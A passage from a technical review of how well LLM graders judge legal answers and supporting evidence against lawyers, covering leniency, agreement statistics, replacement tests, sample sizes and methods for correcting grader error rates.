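The order is worth 5 points out of 10, covering the issues is worth 2, and reaching the right conclusions on them is worth 3. The points for coverage and conclusions are split equally among the issues. Two independent groups of licensed lawyers graded answers to 44 problems, and their total scores agreed at an alpha of 0.87. The closed models agreed with the lawyers fairly well, from 0.62 for GPT-4.1 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The open-weight models did much worse. Gemma 3 scored 0.53 with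 12 billion parameters and 0.20 with 4 billion, and two small models from the Korean company LG scored below 0.20.

These totals probably overstate agreement on the harder questions. Half of the score depends on whether the predicted order matches the real one, which takes little judgment to grade. The published counts for 299 individual issues allow a stricter comparison. The table treats the first group of lawyers' grades as correct and shows how well others recognised whether an answer covered an issue.

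| Compared with the first group of lawyers | Covered issues recognised | Uncovered issues recognised | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of lawyers | 73% | 89% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97% | 43% | 0.39 |

GPT-4.1-mini marked as present more than half of the issues that the lawyers said were missing. The larger GPT-4.1 was more lenient, recognising only 30% of them as missing. Lee, On and colleagues found that smaller versions of the closed models were generally stricter and agreed better with the lawyers. They attribute the leniency to graders mistaking similar legal concepts for the same one. That mistake would matter at least as much in support grading, where a search engine selects texts because they resemble the question.

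Grading issue by issue still worked better than giving one overall score. The graders agreed less with one another when they scored each answer from 0 to 10 in one step, with the full judgment to consult. Lee, On and colleagues also used the issue rubrics as a reward in reinforcement learning. The trained model reached more correct conclusions but covered fewer issues, although the rubrics measured both.

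### Can a grader stand in for a lawyer?

Two studies use a replacement test, which measures whether a grader agrees with a panel as closely as one of its members does. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied it in *LEXAM* to answers to Swiss law exam questions. Three experts with Swiss law degrees each scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. They agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.49, and their scores differed by about two points on average.

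The LLM grader's score for each answer was the lowest of the scores given by GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The grader was compared with each of the three experts on whose score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The grader was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert. It passed the test against all three experts, even without the usual allowance in its favour.

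Taking the lowest score counteracts leniency, which varied between models. Fan and colleagues compared four graders and found that GPT-4o was the most generous, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter. For a support grader that answers YES or NO, the same method would mean accepting a text only if all three models answered YES. This would help less if the models made the same mistakes. The graders differed most from the experts on answers where the experts disagreed most with each other, so passing the test is weak evidence about borderline cases.

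Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues got a more mixed result in BenGER. They chose 45 solutions to German legal cases: 15 by people, 15 by people using AI and 15 by AI alone. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who had written it. GPT-5.4-mini also graded each solution, using a reference solution and ten general criteria such as correct result, legal basis and application to the facts.

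GPT-5.4-mini was no more lenient than the reviewers overall. Its average score was within 0.01 points of theirs on a 100-point scale, but its score for a typical solution differed from their average by 10.8 points. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. GPT-5.4-mini's kappa with the reviewers on whether a solution should pass was 0.60.

Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers. To see whether this is good, one can estimate how well a fourth reviewer would have done. The reliability is 0.63 for one reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three, which gives:

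expected correlation = √(0.63 × 0.84) ≈ 0.73

By this rough estimate, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the panel about as well as another human reviewer would have.

One version of the replacement test used the grade given by the person who wrote the exam case as the standard. In that version, all six LLM graders did worse on solutions written by AI than on solutions written by people, with or without AI help. GPT-5.4-mini matched three of the five reviewers on the solutions written by people, which was enough to pass, but none on those written by AI.

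Part of this failure may come from the small sample. Each reviewer graded only 7 to 21 solutions in total, fewer than the 50 to 100 that the test's designers recommend, and a grader passes only if the evidence in its favour is statistically significant. The pass is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers matched runs from 15% to 95%. But the correlation with the reviewers was also lower on AI-written solutions, at 0.64, so these solutions probably are harder for the LLM to grade.

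A support grader that reads original statutes would avoid this problem in the evidence. The problem could still arise when a system shows the grader an AI-written summary of a case. Many reference answers are also AI-written, including most of those in Legal-R1, so grading results for human-written exam solutions may not carry over to them.

### A strict grader of answers about statutes

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a strict legal grader. It uses 876 questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's official answers as references. GPT-4o both answered the questions and graded the answers. The grading prompt told it to return 1 if an answer was factually correct and comprehensive enough compared with the official one, and 0 otherwise. Two human raters then checked the grades.

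| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and rejected 28.0%. GPT-4o and the humans both accepted 61.2% of all answers, which gives GPT-4o a true positive rate of 85%. They both rejected 27.1%, which gives it a true negative rate of 97%. Kappa is about 0.74. The strict grader in the earlier filter example has these same rates.

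The large share of correct answers gave GPT-4o more chances to wrongly answer NO, but this does not explain its strictness. It wrongly rejected 15% of the correct answers and wrongly accepted 3% of the incorrect ones. In Thakur and colleagues' model of leniency for quiz graders, a P_+ of 0.5 means no lean towards either verdict, and GPT-4o's P_+ is about 0.18.

The same model was too lenient about support at TREC and was the most generous of four graders on Swiss exams. A developer therefore can't assume that a model strict on one task will be strict on another. The prompt may have made the difference here, since it required answers to be comprehensive as well as correct.

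The human check is limited because both raters helped write the paper and had no specialist legal training, so it was not a comparison with lawyers. Chae and colleagues argue that the official answers and the relevant legal texts made specialist knowledge unnecessary. The raters agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.88), but two people without legal training could easily make the same mistake.

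Chae and colleagues also don't report how many answers the raters checked. If there were about 110, the 0.9% would be one of roughly 30 incorrect answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the true negative rate would extend down to about 83%.

One disputed answer shows that agreement between the grader and human raters can depend on who the raters are. The question was whether a vehicle ramp open to the outside air needed fire detectors. The official answer cited an exemption for places where outside air flows through and advised the owner to consult the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed eight kinds of exempt place, including that one. The grader rejected GPT-4o's answer, but the human raters accepted it. A fire-safety lawyer might agree with the grader, because the owner can't tell from the list which exemption covers the ramp.

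### The reading that no grader reproduced

An LLM grader can agree closely with a panel overall while consistently failing to reflect one member's grades. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 LLM graders with three qualified examiners on a mock Thai bar exam. The LLMs and examiners all graded the same 15 answers from 0 to 10 and saw the same question, reference answer and official grading rules.

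On 12 of the answers, the examiners agreed with each other about as well as a panel of three leading LLMs did, with alphas of 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLMs. The other three answers all responded to a question about when a director's actions bind a company. Each reached the correct result but cited only the general rule, Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code. None mentioned the exception that decides the case, Section 1023/1, which covers people who deal with the company in good faith.

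Under the grading rules, an answer with the correct result gets 0 or 1 point if its reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good. The rules do not specify how serious it is to omit the decisive section. Examiner A treated the omission as nearly fatal, while B and C treated it as minor.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
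|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Of the 26 graders, 22 gave scores in or near the range used by B and C, and three scored between that range and A's. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, averaging 2.33, but did not consistently score in A's range. Larger and more expensive models were no more likely to grade as A did.

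The three leading models all mentioned the missing section in their explanations of all three grades, but still rated the reasoning as acceptable. Their scores were near the majority's, but often slightly below those of B and C.

Three answers to one question are too few to show that LLM graders always side with a majority, and only one examiner held the minority view. But support graders will face a very similar dispute. Like the no-exception passage, these answers give the right result but omit the rule that qualifies it. A reader like A would return NO, while readers like B and C might well return YES.

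Akarajaradwong and colleagues also warn that developers who pick the grader that agrees best with a panel's average will tend to reject any grader that shares the minority view. This would be a mistake for a filter that needs the strict reading. Developers can avoid this by deciding in advance whether a missing exception means NO and putting that rule in the prompt.

### What a reference answer adds and what it costs

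Giving a grader the reference answer usually makes it more accurate. *LegalRewardBench*, the October 2026 benchmark, measures this on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. In each pair, the grader must choose the better answer. The table shows accuracy on all tasks and on the 124 pairs that involve drafting documents such as indictments.

| Grader | All tasks, no reference | All tasks, with reference | Drafting, no reference | Drafting, with reference |
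|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 71.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 82.3% | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 65.3% |

With the reference, all six graders improved overall, by 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points. The gain was largest on tasks with a definite answer, such as predicting a sentence or the outcome of a case, where GPT-5.2 rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. On drafting, three graders improved and three got worse. These changes were smaller and, with only 124 pairs, could be due to chance, but one sample document is plausibly a poor guide to all the good ways of writing it.

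A reference also helped more than training did. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, the model that Legal-R1 uses as its grader, on about 39,000 pairs of legal answers. Training raised its accuracy to 79.0% at best, while the untrained model reached 82.3% with a reference. Asking graders to write their own rubric first did not reliably help, and it cut Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers suggest that such rubrics are generic and miss the specific legal issues, which fits Nagl's emphasis on task-specific rubrics.

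The benchmark's design probably exaggerates how much a reference helps a grader. Annotators wrote the rubrics partly from the reference answers, and those rubrics guided both the automatic scores and the human checks that decided which answer was better. A grader that sees the reference therefore sees part of what determined the correct choice. The researchers also discarded pairs on which the human check disagreed with the automatic preference. This may have removed some of the cases where a good answer departs from the reference and the reference could mislead a grader.

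Answers that say more than the reference are one such case. Chae and colleagues found that most of GPT-4o's false NOs came when the official answer was short and the new answer gave more specific detail. A support grader with the same bias could make serious errors with statutes, which usually say more than a short reference answer. It might reject a section that contains the whole rule and five exceptions, and accept a brief summary whose wording is closer to the reference. A prompt could reduce this risk by stating that extra detail counts against a text only if it contradicts or qualifies the reference answer.

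In BenGER, the grader and the reviewers disagreed mostly about presentation and about results that a solution reached by different reasoning from the reference. Nagl notes that German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, even if it departs from the model solution. However, Nagl found no study that had deliberately tested whether a legal grader would accept alternative solutions.

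The correct grade for support is less obvious when a passage reaches the right verdict for a different reason. Suppose a passage says that Victorian courts usually deal with pre-trial publicity by postponing the trial, so they rarely need to excuse jurors. This passage leads to the same "No" as the reference answer in the jury example, but it does not support the statement that directions usually solve the problem. An answer grader might reasonably accept postponement as another defensible explanation, but a strict support grader should return NO.

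However, the grader would be wrong to reject a different source for the same proposition. The reference answer to the blacklist question draws on three articles of Chinese law. If a binding court interpretation stated the whole rule in one paragraph, it would support the answer just as well. A grader that treats the reference answer as a list of expected citations would reject that interpretation, and a system trained on such verdicts would learn to look only for the sources used in the reference answer.

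## How to validate and correct a legal support grader

The published comparisons with lawyers don't provide the error rates a developer needs, and a grader's performance on one task doesn't reliably predict its performance on another. The developer therefore has to measure the grader on the task it will be used for, which usually requires lawyers to label a few hundred items. The developer can use the measured rates to correct an average score and to help decide which remedies for leniency are worth adopting.

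### A validation study, step by step

1. Write down what counts as support. The rule should settle the most common disputes: whether a text must support every part of the answer, whether a missing exception means NO, whether commentary counts, and which jurisdiction and date apply. Give the lawyers and the grader the same wording.
2. Draw the items from what the search system actually returns, and set aside a separate sample for developing the prompt.
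3. Have at least two qualified lawyers label every item independently, without seeing the grader's verdict.
4. Have a third lawyer settle disagreements, also without seeing the grader's verdict. Keep the original labels.
5. Fix the model, prompt and settings, then run the grader and count any outputs that the software cannot read.
6. Report the true positive and true negative rates with confidence intervals, along with the base rate and how often the lawyers agreed.

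Fan and colleagues did much of this for their exam answers. Two researchers with doctoral-level legal training refined the prompt in a pilot. After only brief instructions, the three experts then scored randomly drawn answers blind and independently.

Looking for negatives only among the items that the grader has rejected would bias the results. The grader got every one of those negatives right, so its true negative rate would appear to be 100%. Rechecking only the items on which the grader and the lawyers disagree would also bias the results, because it can change a label in the grader's favour but never against it. A fair recheck also needs a sample of the items on which they agree.

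The way software handles unreadable outputs can distort a grader's results. In a debate experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a model's first verdict, and kept no count of these cases. A legal grader whose software defaulted to YES would look lenient for reasons unrelated to law. Yang and colleagues also found no reliable improvement from one MiniMax model release to the next, so a developer who switches to a newer version should repeat the validation.

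### How many items the lawyers must label

The usual formula for estimating a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a true negative rate near 0.8 and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 negatives. A margin of 10 points requires only 62. For a true positive rate near 0.95, a 5-point margin requires only about 73 supporting items, because rates close to 1 vary less from sample to sample.

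Nobody knows which items are negative until the lawyers have labelled them. If 40% of items support the answer, the lawyers must label about 410 to find 246 negatives. With two lawyers labelling each item, that is 820 judgments, or about 68 hours of work at five minutes each. If 86% of items support the answer, the lawyers must label about 1,760.

These numbers are also correct only if the grader's errors are independent, which is unlikely for passages returned for the same question. The standard adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of passages per question and r is the correlation between errors on the same question. With five passages per question and a correlation of 0.2, the required number of negatives rises from 246 to 443. Sampling one passage per question makes this adjustment unnecessary.

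The simple formula is unreliable for small samples and extreme rates. If a grader rejects all 30 negatives in a test, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which handles such cases better, runs from 89% to 100%.

### Hard negatives for the jury question

A random sample may contain mostly easy negatives. A grader could reject every passage on an unrelated subject, have a true negative rate of 95%, and still accept every passage that leaves out an exception. Developers can test for this by building negatives of known kinds. The table gives invented examples for the question of whether jurors must be excused after seeing pre-trial publicity.

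| Kind of negative | Text given to the grader | Why the verdict is NO |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage removed | Passages on bail, sentencing and other subjects | Nothing addresses publicity |
| Neighbouring provision | "In Victoria, a juror who knows a witness must tell the judge, who may excuse the juror." | It covers a different reason for excusing jurors |
| Repealed version | The direction passage, marked as repealed | The words fit, but the provision is no longer in force |
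| Another jurisdiction's rule | The English passage | It is not Victorian law |
| Rule without its exception | The no-exception passage | It says jurors always remain, while the answer says "usually" |

Franzone and colleagues removed the gold passage and its neighbouring provisions. If the gold passage came from section 5.7.3 of the manual, they removed everything under 5.7, including 5.7.11, in case another provision there also supported the answer. This makes the labels less likely to be wrong, but it also removes some of the passages most likely to mislead a grader. They did not construct the other three kinds. The mock Thai bar exam provided a natural example of a rule without its exception.

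Lawyers should label these constructed items too. Removing the gold passage doesn't guarantee a negative, because another passage may state the same rule. The repealed version is a fair test only if the grader's input includes the fact that it was repealed. If the system doesn't store that information, a YES is due to missing data rather than a misreading.

Small edits to a passage are especially informative. Deleting the direction passage's sentence about jurors who cannot be impartial should change the verdict from YES to NO. A grader that returns YES both times is not checking for the exception, even if its overall scores are high.

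The developer should report a separate true negative rate for each kind. With 62 items of each kind, or 310 in total, the margin of error for each rate would be about 10 percentage points for rates near 0.8. The developer should also keep these rates separate from the rate on ordinary search results, because the constructed set contains far more hard cases than the grader would normally see.

### Why agreement scores can mislead

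Cohen's kappa can make a good grader look poor when most items have the same label, because chance agreement is then high. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, gives the general formula. For two raters and YES or NO labels, it becomes:

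AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = 2 × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of items marked YES, averaged over the two raters. Chance agreement is at most 0.5 and falls as the labels become more lopsided. The table applies both measures to the grader that correctly labels 90% of supporting passages and 75% of the others, and to a grader that always returns YES.

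| Grader | Items that support the answer | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 75% | 40% | 81% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 90% and 75% | 10% | 76.5% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Always YES | 86% | 86% | 0 | 0.84 |

The grader is equally good in the first two rows, and AC1 reflects this by barely changing, while kappa falls by almost half. But AC1 also gives an excellent score to the grader in the third row, which never rejects anything. A developer who replaced kappa with AC1 could therefore miss the fault that the validation should find.

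AC2 extends AC1 to graded scales by giving partial credit for near misses. In the Bloomberg Law study, Pradhan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.35 for GPT-4o but an AC2 of 0.63 or 0.78, depending on how much credit near misses receive. Their kappa gives no partial credit, which accounts for part of the gap, so the gap does not measure the effect of lopsided labels alone. When the only labels are YES and NO, there are no near misses, and AC2 is the same as AC1.

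The verbal labels for kappa don't transfer to AC1 either. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same psychiatric diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565, conventionally "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which would count as "substantial" on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using kappa's labels for AC1.

### Can the grader replace a lawyer?

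Error rates treat the lawyers' settled labels as correct. The replacement test instead compares the grader with each lawyer in turn. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out the version that Fan and colleagues used:

1. Leave out one lawyer. On each item, compare how well the grader and that lawyer agree with the remaining lawyers.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the lawyer, and the share on which the lawyer does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
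3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the lawyer's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat for each lawyer and adjust for the number of tests. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three people and 50 to 100 items, so the two lawyers who are enough for estimating error rates are too few here. They suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts because expert labels are expensive. That allowance is generous in a field where a false YES can have serious consequences. Fan and colleagues set ε to zero.

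Like AC1, the test has trouble with lopsided labels. Suppose three lawyers agree on all 100 items, marking 90 YES and 10 NO. A grader that always returns YES ties with every lawyer on 90 items and loses on 10. Its share of wins and ties is 0.90 and each lawyer's is 1.00. The gap is only 0.10, so with an ε of 0.2 the grader passes against all three. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and propose weighting each item by how rare its majority label is. The 10 NO items then count as much as the 90 YES items, the gap grows to 0.50, and the grader fails. Any legal replacement test should use this weighting or sample roughly equal numbers of YES and NO items.

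If a developer can afford only one senior lawyer, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing the grader with less expert people. Law students could label the same items, and the developer would then test whether the grader or a student matches the lawyer's labels better.

The original test needs the same people to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement, which helps when busy lawyers can each label only part of a set. Their test repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the grader's, and measures how much agreement changes. The replacement may reduce agreement by at most:

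allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among the humans)

If the lawyers' agreement is 0.60, the allowed loss is 0.04. The grader passes if the resampling shows, with 95% confidence, that the loss is smaller than the allowed loss. The always-YES grader would fail on the 100 items above because the lawyers agreed perfectly, which makes the allowed loss zero.

The test often needs only about 100 items, though YES/NO labels require more. In simulations with four labels, when a grader was truly better than the humans, the test accepted it 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even random verdicts can then pass. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, none of them legal, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the standard prompt. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised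 this to 47%.

A grader that passes either test may still be a poor filter. If the lawyers and the grader all overlook the same repealed provision, their agreement won't reveal the mistake. The tests also favour the majority view. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a grader that followed a smaller group of annotators rarely passed when the larger group dominated.

### Correcting a measured YES rate

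A developer who knows a grader's error rates can correct its overall YES rate. Write s for the true share of supporting items, TPR for the true positive rate and TNR for the true negative rate. Collecting the terms that contain s in the earlier formula for the share marked YES gives:

observed = (1 − TNR) + s × (TPR + TNR − 1)

Solving for s gives the correction:

s = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

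Lee and colleagues recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The lenient grader from the filter example has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, and it marks 83.4% of sets YES. The corrected share is (0.834 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.084 / 0.21 = 0.40, which matches the true share.

The bottom of the fraction is Youden's J. As J approaches zero, the correction magnifies every small error in the other numbers. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share as:

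variance = [observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − s)² × TNR × (1 − TNR) / m₀ + s² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of items the grader has marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of negatives and positives the lawyers have labelled. The table compares the lenient grader with the strict one (TPR 0.85, TNR 0.97), assuming m₀ = m₁ = 200.

| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
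| Observed YES rate | 83.4% | 35.8% |
| Corrected rate | 40% | 40% |
| 95% interval, very many grader verdicts | 22% to 58% | 37% to 43% |
| 95% interval, 100 grader verdicts | 1% to 79% | 28% to 52% |

If the lawyers instead labelled 400 random items and the developer ignored the grader, the interval would run from 35% to 45%. Even unlimited verdicts from the lenient grader therefore give a less precise estimate than the labels used to calibrate it would. The strict grader gives a more precise estimate than the lawyers' labels, but only with a large number of verdicts.

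If a grader is lenient, labelling more negatives helps a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from its TNR. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind first, then using the error rates from those to decide how to split the remaining labels. In this example the best split is about 307 negatives and 93 positives, which narrows the margin from 18 points to 16.

The correction still works if the share of supporting items changes, but it fails if the grader's error rates change. Suppose a new search engine returns more convincing hard negatives and the strict grader's TNR drops from 0.97 to 0.80. If 40% of items still support the reference answer, the grader would mark 46% YES. Correcting with the old rates would give 52%, which would wrongly suggest a large improvement.

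The correction also applies only to an average. It shows that more than half of the lenient grader's YES verdicts are false, but not which ones, so it can correct an evaluation of a search system but can't be used to choose what a filter should discard.

The formula doesn't fix a reward either. Applied to single verdicts, it turns each YES into about 1.19 and each NO into about −3.57. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the advantages are the same as with rewards of 1 and 0. If the reward has other terms, the formula only multiplies the weight of the support verdicts by about 4.8, including the wrong ones.

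### Using several graders

Voting changes individual verdicts, so it could help a filter or a reward. Jain and colleagues compared several rules for combining their 14 graders of code feedback. The best rule was a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four graders reject it.

| Rule | Invalid comments accepted (false YES) | Valid comments rejected (false NO) |
|---|---|---|
| Most single graders | More than 75% | Less than 4% |
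| Majority vote | 80.8% | Not reported |
| Veto by four graders | 69.1% | 4.5% |
| Veto by any one grader | About 26% | Up to 42% |

The last row follows from two other results. The 14 graders unanimously accepted about 26% of the invalid comments and about 58% of the valid ones. Missing verdicts account for some of the other 42% of valid comments, so the share that at least one grader rejected may be a little lower.

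The four-grader veto would barely improve a filter. With 40 supporting and 60 non-supporting sets, it would keep 38 of the supporting sets and 41 of the others, for a precision of 48%, compared with 46% for the single lenient grader. A veto by any one grader would raise precision to about 60% but could discard 17 of the 40 supporting sets. Choosing the number of votes needed for a veto also requires human labels, because the best threshold depends on how the graders err.

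A majority vote can make leniency worse. If three independent graders each correctly reject a bad item 25% of the time, a majority will reject it only 16% of the time. Voting usually helps when each voter is right more than half the time, but lenient graders are usually wrong about bad evidence. Requiring a YES from all three would raise the TNR from 25% to 58% and lower the TPR from 96% to 88%, but only if their errors were independent.

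The errors of a panel's members are seldom independent. Yang and colleagues asked the same model several times which of two answers was better and took the majority verdict. For Qwen3 models on one difficult benchmark, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means the votes are always right or wrong together. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. MiniMax models had lower correlations, from 0.66 to 0.71. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. A developer should therefore measure how often the panel's members accept the same bad passages before paying for more members.

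### Statistical models of grader error

Jain and colleagues' regression method extends the correction formula to many graders and systems at once. It estimates the systems' true success rates and the graders' error rates by finding the values that best fit the observed shares of YES verdicts. With 14 systems and 14 graders, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns. Human labels for a few systems keep the solution from simply reproducing the graders' leniency.

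Without any human labels, the largest error in a system's estimated success rate averaged 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one system, the method matched the best veto, whose largest error was 2.8 points, and with labels for five, the error fell to 1.2 points. The improvement is real but less dramatic than it sounds, because the six systems with human labels had true success rates between 86.5% and 95.4%, so guessing 91% for all of them would have been wrong by at most 4.5 points. Labelling the output of five systems took about 200 hours. The method also assumes that a grader makes errors at the same rate for every system. Because it changes no verdicts, it adds no false NOs but also cannot improve a filter.

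Bayesian models can combine human and LLM labels while tracking the uncertainty in both. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) presents one for RAG systems. Its estimates include how often a system behaves properly, meaning that it answers correctly when the search found everything needed and declines to answer when it did not. GPT-4o-mini graded whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer general-knowledge questions that each need two passages. It recognised 77% of the sufficient sets and wrongly accepted 17% to 19% of the insufficient ones.

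That grader is much better than the lenient one, but its labels still added little. With 200 human-labelled cases, the 95% interval for proper behaviour was 9.4 percentage points wide. Adding 5,000 LLM-labelled cases narrowed it to 8.0 points and left the average error almost unchanged. Von Däniken and colleagues also found that human labels on the retrieved evidence were usually more informative about proper behaviour than the same number of labels on the answers. A legal developer with a small budget for this kind of evaluation could reasonably spend most of it on labelling the evidence.

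Another kind of Bayesian model can show when a grader is lenient. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute, predict each score from features of the grader and the item. A version for YES or NO verdicts on legal evidence might be:

log-odds of YES = a + b × grader + c × missing exception + d × (grader × missing exception)

Here "grader" is 1 for the LLM and 0 for a lawyer, and "missing exception" is 1 if the passage leaves out a necessary exception. b shows whether the LLM is more lenient than the lawyers when no exception is missing, and d shows how much more lenient it becomes, relative to the lawyers, when one is missing. Similar terms could cover length or foreign law. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the approach on simulated data. Developers can use it to find which mistakes the prompt should address, but it doesn't change any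 verdict.

### Asking for more than a YES

Two changes to the task could make a grader stricter. One is to require a quotation from the passage with every YES. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the passage, which catches support that the grader has invented or remembered from training. But this check doesn't establish whether the quotation supports the answer. The contempt passage contains a sentence about publicity and jury trials, and a grader that confuses topic with support would probably quote it.

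Requiring quotations can also cause false NOs if the software rejects any YES without an exact match. Jain and colleagues had their graders copy out each comment before judging it, and 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, often because the copy didn't match the original. Looser text matching and other repairs reduced this to 3.5%. A legal grading system should allow for differences in spacing and punctuation, and let the grader quote several sentences when the support is spread across a provision.

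The other change is to split the reference answer into claims and check each one separately. The jury answer contains two claims, that jurors need not always be excused and that directions usually deal with the prejudice. The direction passage supports both, but the no-exception passage doesn't support "usually" in the second. In the study with Korean lawyers, grading issue by issue worked better than giving one overall score.

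Checking each claim separately makes a false NO more likely, because every check has to succeed. If a grader recognises true support for a claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept a passage that supports every claim about 90% of the time when there are two claims and 77% of the time when there are five. The grader would therefore wrongly reject good evidence most often when the reference answer is long and has many conditions. A developer can reduce these errors by checking only the claims that the written definition of support treats as essential, and by showing the grader all the retrieved texts together when no single text covers all of those claims.
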